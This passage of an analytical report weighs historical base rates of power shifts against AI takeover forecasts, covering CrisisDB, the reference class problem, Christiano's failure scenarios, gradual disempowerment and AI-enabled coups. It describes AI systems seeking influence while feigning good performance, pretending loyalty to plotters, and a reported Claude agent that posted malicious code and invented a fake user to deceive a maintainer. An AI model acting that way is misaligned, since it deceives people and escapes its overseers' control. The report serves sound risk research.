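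Other well-known cases would also qualify. The Trịnh lords governed northern Vietnam on behalf of the Lê emperors for about two centuries, and the Tokugawa shoguns governed Japan in the emperors' name until the 1860s. Neither family took the throne, so adding them lowers the share in the top row to one in eight. A complete sampling frame would also include obscure cases, and nobody can tell beforehand whether they would raise or lower the share.

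### How little a small sample settles

Suppose a full study followed all these rules and found 3 seizures in 10 cases. To estimate the underlying rate, the researcher can start from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a standard choice when there is little prior information. This is equivalent to adding half a seizure and half a case of another ending to the data. The 3 seizures and 7 other endings update the distribution to Beta(3.5, 7.5), which has an average of 3.5 ÷ 11, or 32%. There is then a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 9% and 61%.

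| Seizures found | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 21% | 2% to 56% |
| 3 in 10 | 32% | 9% to 61% |
| 30 in 100 | 30% | 22% to 39% |

Ten cases are too few to show whether seizures are unusual or most shifts end in them. If the ten are five pairs, each so closely linked that the second case adds no information, the data amount to 1.5 seizures in 5 cases and the interval widens to between 5% and 72%. These ranges also account only for chance. In the pilot, changing the definition alone moved the share from 0% to 67%.

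A hundred cases would be a great improvement, but history may not contain a hundred independent examples of servants who governed for hereditary rulers. A researcher could find more cases by loosening the criteria for inclusion, but those cases would resemble one another less.

### CrisisDB, a sample that includes averted disasters

Members of the Seshat project have already built a large historical sample that tries to include disasters that didn't happen. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) presents this sample, CrisisDB, which describes 168 periods of crisis from prehistory to the industrial age. The researchers built it because earlier writers had relied on a few well-known cases, such as the fall of the Roman Empire. They found that the consequences of crises varied widely, did not correlate with one another and were largely unpredictable, and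 they concluded that there was no typical crisis.

*What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (Florian Jehn, 2024) describes a database that includes crises whether or not they ended badly. A period counts as a crisis if unrest, institutional decline or political instability seems to be rising compared with roughly the previous fifty years. The team behind the database consulted experts and searched the literature, found 250 cases, and kept the 168 with enough data. About half led to some kind of civil war and about 5% to some form of collapse. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but some lasted less than a year and others more than two centuries.

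*Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026) sounds gloomier, reporting that the vast majority of cases ended in massive loss of life, the failure of critical institutions, civil war or complete collapse. The two descriptions are compatible, because a crisis can avoid collapse and still go badly in other ways. The paper's severity score adds up 15 possible outcomes. In the similar list for *Navigating Polycrisis*, an assassination and a collapse are each a single entry, so such a total can hide large differences. Anyone studying seizures would do better to use the separate entries for assassinations and depositions.

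In a few cases the pressure rose but the worst did not follow. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) examines four of them: the early Roman Republic, England in the early nineteenth century, Russia under Alexander II, and the United States in the Progressive Era. In Rome, ordinary citizens repeatedly protested against debt, military service and their exclusion from office, and between 494 and 287 BC the ruling families gave way on one demand after another. Those families had a reason to compromise because they needed the protesters as soldiers in Rome's frequent wars.

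Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues chose these four cases because they ended mildly, so they can't show how often reform prevents disaster. Jehn reports that in the full database, the extent of reform did not correlate with the severity of the crisis. Whether a crisis counts as "averted" also depends on how long a society is observed afterward. Similar grievances returned in Rome, where more than a century of intermittent civil conflict began in 133 BC. Russia had a revolution in 1917.

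The main doubt about the sample, which Jehn raises, is that it may contain too few minor crises, because a period in which almost nothing happened is less likely to leave a record. In his later essay *Reform or ruin* (2025), he adds that four case studies could always be cherry-picked. The 82 cases the team set aside for lack of data may have been quieter than the rest, which would tilt the sample further towards disasters. But CrisisDB includes some very quiet cases. In eighth-century Java, for example, ruling families of different religions competed for power largely without violence, and many historians don't call the period a crisis.

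Other critics distrust how Seshat codes history. *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, by Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues, examined the project's earlier data on religion and found that a single research assistant without specialist knowledge had usually coded each entry, with no measure of agreement between coders. For one region of China, 110 data points came from only 16 separate observations, because the assistants had copied codes from one period to the next. The Seshat team later retracted the main article based on those data, after other researchers showed that its result depended on treating missing evidence as evidence of absence. Users of CrisisDB should check how many of its codes rest on separate sources, although these findings don't show that it has the same faults.

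CrisisDB would still miss some gradual power shifts because its cases are chosen for rising stress. Regents who govern competently in the ruler's name may cause no visible stress for a century.

### Why no sample is neutral

Even with every precaution above, a sceptic can object to the entry rule. The Ranas were hereditary prime ministers, but they were also a military family that took power in a massacre, and the rulers of a small state beside British India. Each description places them in a different reference class, and each class may have a different rate of seizures. The researcher can't use the evidence to choose between the classes, because they have to decide which similarities matter before there is anything to count.

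Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek explains that the probability of an event can change with the way we classify it. He argues that versions of the problem affect all the main interpretations of probability, including the view that a probability is a personal degree of belief, although many people see it as an objection only to the view that probabilities are frequencies. Relying on judgement instead of counting therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because the person judging still has to decide which facts are relevant. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, identifies that decision as the real difficulty.

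Choosing a narrower class doesn't solve the problem either, because the cases become more alike but fewer. Eventually the class contains only the case in question, and no rate can be calculated. In the pilot, requiring a gradual beginning reduced the sample from six cases to two.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem of choosing a reference class for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. An insurer can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened and adjust its classes, but a historian who wants to know how one unprecedented shift will end has no such record.

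The objection is hard to answer because whoever writes the rule knows some history. Someone who has read about the mayors of the palace and the Hōjō will write a rule that fits those cases, and may favour one ending without noticing.

The sceptic is right that no sample is neutral, but critics can dispute a stated rule. Someone who thinks the Ranas don't belong in the pilot can remove them and see the share rise from one in six to one in five. Allison's critics could recount his rivalries because he had published the list, whereas someone who only mentions Caesar gives critics no list to check. *A bad time for (some) theories but a good time for history?*, a defence of Seshat by its own researchers, similarly argues that other scholars can even bias open data to fit their own theories, but everyone can see them doing it.

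The two sides could each write an entry rule before anyone codes a case, then publish the results of both. If the rules gave 15% and 20%, the choice between them would hardly matter. If they gave 5% and 60%, collecting more cases under either rule would not settle the dispute, and the two sides would have to argue about which past cases are similar enough to count.

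## What a historical frequency could tell us about AI

Suppose a fair count showed that 20% of gradual power shifts had ended in a seizure within a century. It would then be wrong to think that gradual shifts nearly always end that way, or that they almost never do. A forecaster could also start from 20% for AI and adjust it for what they know about this shift.

The adjustment is easiest in odds, which start at 0.25. Suppose the rising party had commanded the army three times as often in the shifts that ended in a seizure as in the others. If AI systems came to control the weapons, the odds would triple to 0.75, a 43% chance. The factor of three comes from comparing past cases, but no rising party in those cases could make thousands of copies of itself in a day. The forecaster therefore can't estimate a factor for that ability from the sample and has to argue for one. Disagreements about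 AI are mostly about how large such factors are.

### Reference classes for an AI catastrophe

The fullest attempt to forecast AI's effects from reference classes, Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), doesn't use power shifts. Freitas-Groff asked how likely superhuman AI was to cause human extinction by 2070, and what share of the resources now available to humans it would control. He looked for sets of past events that the arrival of such an AI might belong to, then estimated how often the bad outcome followed or how much the newcomer took. The table gives his weighted averages over fifty years.

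| Reference class | Measure for extinction | Average | Measure for control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, more intelligent species | Other species that died out because of it | 6.7% | Resources it took over | 6.0% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | None | |
| Governments and companies | None | | Resources they control | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | Chance that a threatening one causes extinction | 3.9% | Chance that a major one transforms society | 13.7% |
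| Current AI systems | Chance that one kills everyone | 0.07% | Projected AI share of the economy | 30.5% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | None | |

Freitas-Groff started with equal weights, lowered them for estimates that largely repeated one another, and sometimes raised them where a class seemed especially fitting. New species received the most weight overall, followed by known extinction threats.

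Choices within a reference class matter as much as the weights given to the classes. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests a 50% risk of extinction for a species that meets a more intelligent one. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average across great apes is 6.25%. Averaging across the roughly 450 species of primate instead gives 0.11%.

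The estimate from inventions has a similar weakness. No invention has yet wiped out humanity, so the result depends heavily on the same Beta(0.5, 0.5) starting assumption used for small samples above. After seven threatening inventions without an extinction, the formula gives 0.5 ÷ 8, or about 6%. After eighty, it gives 0.5 ÷ 81, or 0.6%. Freitas-Groff's estimates for this class cover almost exactly that range, and counting single inventions instead of broad categories could move the result from one end to the other.

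Across all the classes, the estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with an arithmetic mean of about 4% and a geometric mean of about 0.03%. They differ more than a hundredfold because an arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest estimates, while tiny estimates have much more influence on a geometric mean. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but their geometric mean is about 0.1%.

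For AI control of current human resources, the range is 5% to 60% and the averages are about 16% and 26%. The 16% is probably too low because it draws on a 30.5% average for AI's share of the economy, which must be wrong, since the lowest estimate in that average is 34.3%. These figures also measure shares of resources, not chances of a hostile takeover, and Freitas-Groff notes that AI control could in theory improve human prospects. But his extinction figures leave out permanent disempowerment. He therefore expects the total risk of a permanent catastrophe to lie between the two sets of figures.

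Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and non-academic, says it involves many subjective judgements, and encourages readers to adjust the results. He also responds to the complaint that each side can pick the reference class that suits it. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. High figures for extinction, for example, depend largely on comparing AI with humans' effect on other animals.

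None of his classes is a sample of gradual power shifts between human groups. The class of governments and companies comes closest, but it measures how much they control today, not how they gained that control or whether anyone tried to stop them. A case in which ministers slowly took over a king's work would not change any number in the table.

Other attempts have not filled this gap. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that killed 10%, it finds a rate of 0.2% a year. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes an exercise in which experts gave estimates after receiving historical analogies as background. The closest analogies were cyberattacks in which someone tricked people into letting harmful code into widely used software. There were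 too few relevant examples to estimate how often AI systems would attack.

### Whether AI is too different for any base rate

Some people who worry about AI would reject all of these rates because they think AI differs too much from anything in the record. The 2026 essay *But AI is Different* objects that this reply lets them dismiss any historical evidence. When told that rulers controlled coerced populations for millennia, they can reply that slaves had human goals and limited power, whereas a superintelligence would be more alien and more capable. They can dismiss a practical obstacle by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around it. Because the future system is only vaguely specified, they can always claim that it differs in whatever way their argument requires.

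The essay concludes that no observation can change such a belief, and that this is why well-informed people with the same facts put the risk anywhere from 1% to 50%. It adds that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable when they rest on argument alone.

One commenter, which identifies itself as an AI agent, replies that if causes are that hard to establish, grouping AI with coerced populations is as doubtful as leaving it out. It adds that great uncertainty about a possible disaster is a reason for caution. Another commenter thinks history is a good guide to how fast a technology spreads but a poor one to whether AI will do all mental work. Electricity and television didn't do that, but nobody had a clear account of how they could.

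The essay's criticism works best against people who never say which difference matters, because a specific difference can be checked. For example, if someone claims that AI will free rulers from depending on their subjects, researchers can compare past rulers who depended heavily on their subjects with those who depended on them less. The essay also goes too far in saying that no observation could change these beliefs, since some prominent forecasters have changed their estimates in response to recent AI results.

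### Losing control without a seizure

Even if the historical rate of seizures of power did apply to AI, a low rate would be little reassurance, because some of the best-known accounts of AI risk don't require a seizure. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings, described two ways humans could lose control.

His slower account describes what this report calls absorption. People use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, and the measures gradually stop matching what people wanted. Police might reduce reported crime by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. At first people notice such problems and improve the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for people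 to reason about, so they hand the job of correcting it to AI as well. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Christiano's other account does include a decisive event. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well. Such systems would wait until people could no longer recover if many of them failed together. That failure would probably come during a war, natural disaster or cyberattack. It might also be bloodless. A general might give an order, find that the automated army ignores it, and discover that every means of responding has the same fault.

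Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose control even if no AI system sought power. They think economies and states serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on them. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century and pay for much of what people buy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaced them, a government could finance itself by taxing AI profits and would lose less by ignoring its citizens.

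People might try to use one kind of power to protect another, for instance by voting for laws that preserve jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A country that held back on AI could also fall behind its rivals. Each step might look reasonable to the people taking it, and a historian counting seizures of power would not include any of them.

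The main reply from 2026 is that people would resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes problems worse but leave out feedback that would slow them. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812. Conflict could begin before very powerful AI exists, because people would act in anticipation of it. Jedlička also doubts that AI would spread evenly, since Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions.

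Jedlička is probably right that a smooth decline with no serious opposition is unlikely. But his examples are famous because people rebelled, so we can't tell from them how often a disruptive technology provokes a revolt. Resistance can also fail. He acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, although the later Swing riots helped reformers win an election. Kulveit and colleagues would add that the threat of revolt worked on governments that relied on human soldiers, and that AI surveillance could stop a protest before it grew. If Jedlička is right about the conflict and they are right about the surveillance, the shift would be less gradual but not necessarily safer.

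The historical record can test the claim that governments listen to people because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and so can buy the loyalty of elites and the army without taxing the public much. Researchers could check whether citizens lost influence when oil income rose and regained it when the income fell. That comparison wouldn't give a probability for AI, but it would test this part of the argument.

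### Seizures by people using AI

Other writers think the most urgent danger is that a small group that controls AI systems will seize power. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this case in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators have needed officials, workers and soldiers, who may be unwilling to break the law. AI systems that could do all these jobs would remove that check on power.

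They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could demand military AI systems that put the leader's orders above the law. The head of an AI company could have its systems secretly train later ones to be loyal to that executive, until the army was using systems with that loyalty. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to hack military systems or design new weapons. As in earlier coups, the plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army.

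If this is correct, past coup rates are a poor guide to future ones. About half of the recorded attempts failed, and stable democracies have rarely faced any, but human soldiers contributed to both results. But the argument assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and armies willing to rely on it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect armies to be cautious, but think that rivalry between states could rush them. They concede that a coup would be hard if many groups had access to equally powerful AI.

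*AI-enabled coups* proposes safeguards that include independent audits for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and a rule that no one person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The hope is that these would keep opportunities from arising, because leaders might not consider seizing power until they saw a clear chance. One participant in a discussion of the paper raises the possibility that leaders would instead install their own allies to supervise the AI companies, which would protect those leaders from other people's coups while leaving them able to stage their own.

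Human plotters and AI systems could also help each other unintentionally. Davidson and his co-authors note that a person might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal. If the coup succeeded, the systems could then take power from that person.

### Counting opportunities instead of seizures

A successful seizure requires a decisive opportunity and someone willing to take it. The share of shifts that end in a seizure is therefore the share with an opportunity multiplied by the share of those in which someone took it. A count of seizures gives only the product, so rare opportunities that were usually taken can produce the same figure as common ones that were usually passed up.

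Suppose two researchers each study 100 gradual shifts in power and find five seizures. In the first researcher's cases, the rising party had an opportunity to seize power in 50 of the shifts and held back in 45 of them. In the second's, it had an opportunity in only five and took all of them.

| | Opportunities common | Opportunities rare |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts with a decisive opportunity | 50 | 5 |
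| Shifts that ended in a seizure | 5 | 5 |
| Share of opportunities taken | 10% | 100% |
| Seizures if the rising party took 80% of the same opportunities | 40 | 4 |
| Seizures if every shift had an opportunity and people took the usual share | 10 | 100 |

The fourth row applies to AI systems acting for themselves. They might have much the same opportunities as past ministers and generals but different motives, in which case the 5% figure could be far too low or slightly too high. The last row applies to people using AI. Their motives would still be human, so the share of past opportunities that people took is relevant, but AI might give them many more opportunities. The history in which people usually held back is more reassuring about human plotters but more worrying about AI systems, because it means peace depended on restraint that AI systems may not share.

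The behaviour of past servants is weak evidence of whether AI systems would show the same restraint. A regent might leave a child on the throne out of piety, fear of a rival family, or satisfaction with the power he already has. Training determines an AI system's motives, and developers can't yet reliably check what those motives are. A power shift can also end quietly because the ruler gave way in time and removed the opportunity to seize power, as may have happened with some British reforms.

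The number of separate decisions also matters. If an AI system has a 1% chance of defecting at each of 100 independent opportunities, there is a 63% chance that it defects at least once. But copies of the same model may all tend to act the same way. If there is a 1% chance that the model would always defect and a 99% chance that it never would, the overall risk stays at 1% however many opportunities arise. In that case, though, every copy might defect at once, whereas past rulers could hope that some of their generals would stay loyal.

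*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes the ability of AI systems to undermine human control from their tendency to use that ability, and researchers can study the two separately. In 2025 experts broadly agreed that existing systems could not escape control permanently, but they disagreed about how likely AI systems were to gain that ability and use it. Tests of ability and tendency are more relevant to AI behaviour than any count of past seizures of power, even though a system may hide its intentions.

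A historian could still improve the comparison by recording who had an opportunity to seize power, as well as how each case ended. They would look for regents or ministers who controlled the army and the palace guard, faced no strong rival, and could expect other officers to follow them. The evidence of opportunity, like the evidence used to include a case in the sample, would have to come from before the ending. The count would be rough, but unlike a count of seizures, it would show how often people who could seize power held back.

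### The warning of November 2026

In November 2026, Christiano, who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in a lecture that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he considered it roughly a coin flip if development continued as fast as possible. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence in that time at perhaps one in three unless developers slow down.

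His reasons are about what AI can do and how it behaves, not how past power shifts ended. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he changed his view partly because AI had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He also told Patel that security at the leading companies was too weak to prevent theft, so slowing down later would have serious drawbacks, and that developers might not notice in time if things went wrong. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he argued in the lecture that training rewards high scores rather than real help. As an example of where this can lead, he described a test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code, then invented a second user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it.

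A sample of gradual shifts that lasted for generations would also be limited evidence about this forecast, because the predicted takeover would happen within one to three years. In 2019, Christiano wrote that he expected a slower failure, but that sufficiently fast progress would make a sudden takeover more likely.
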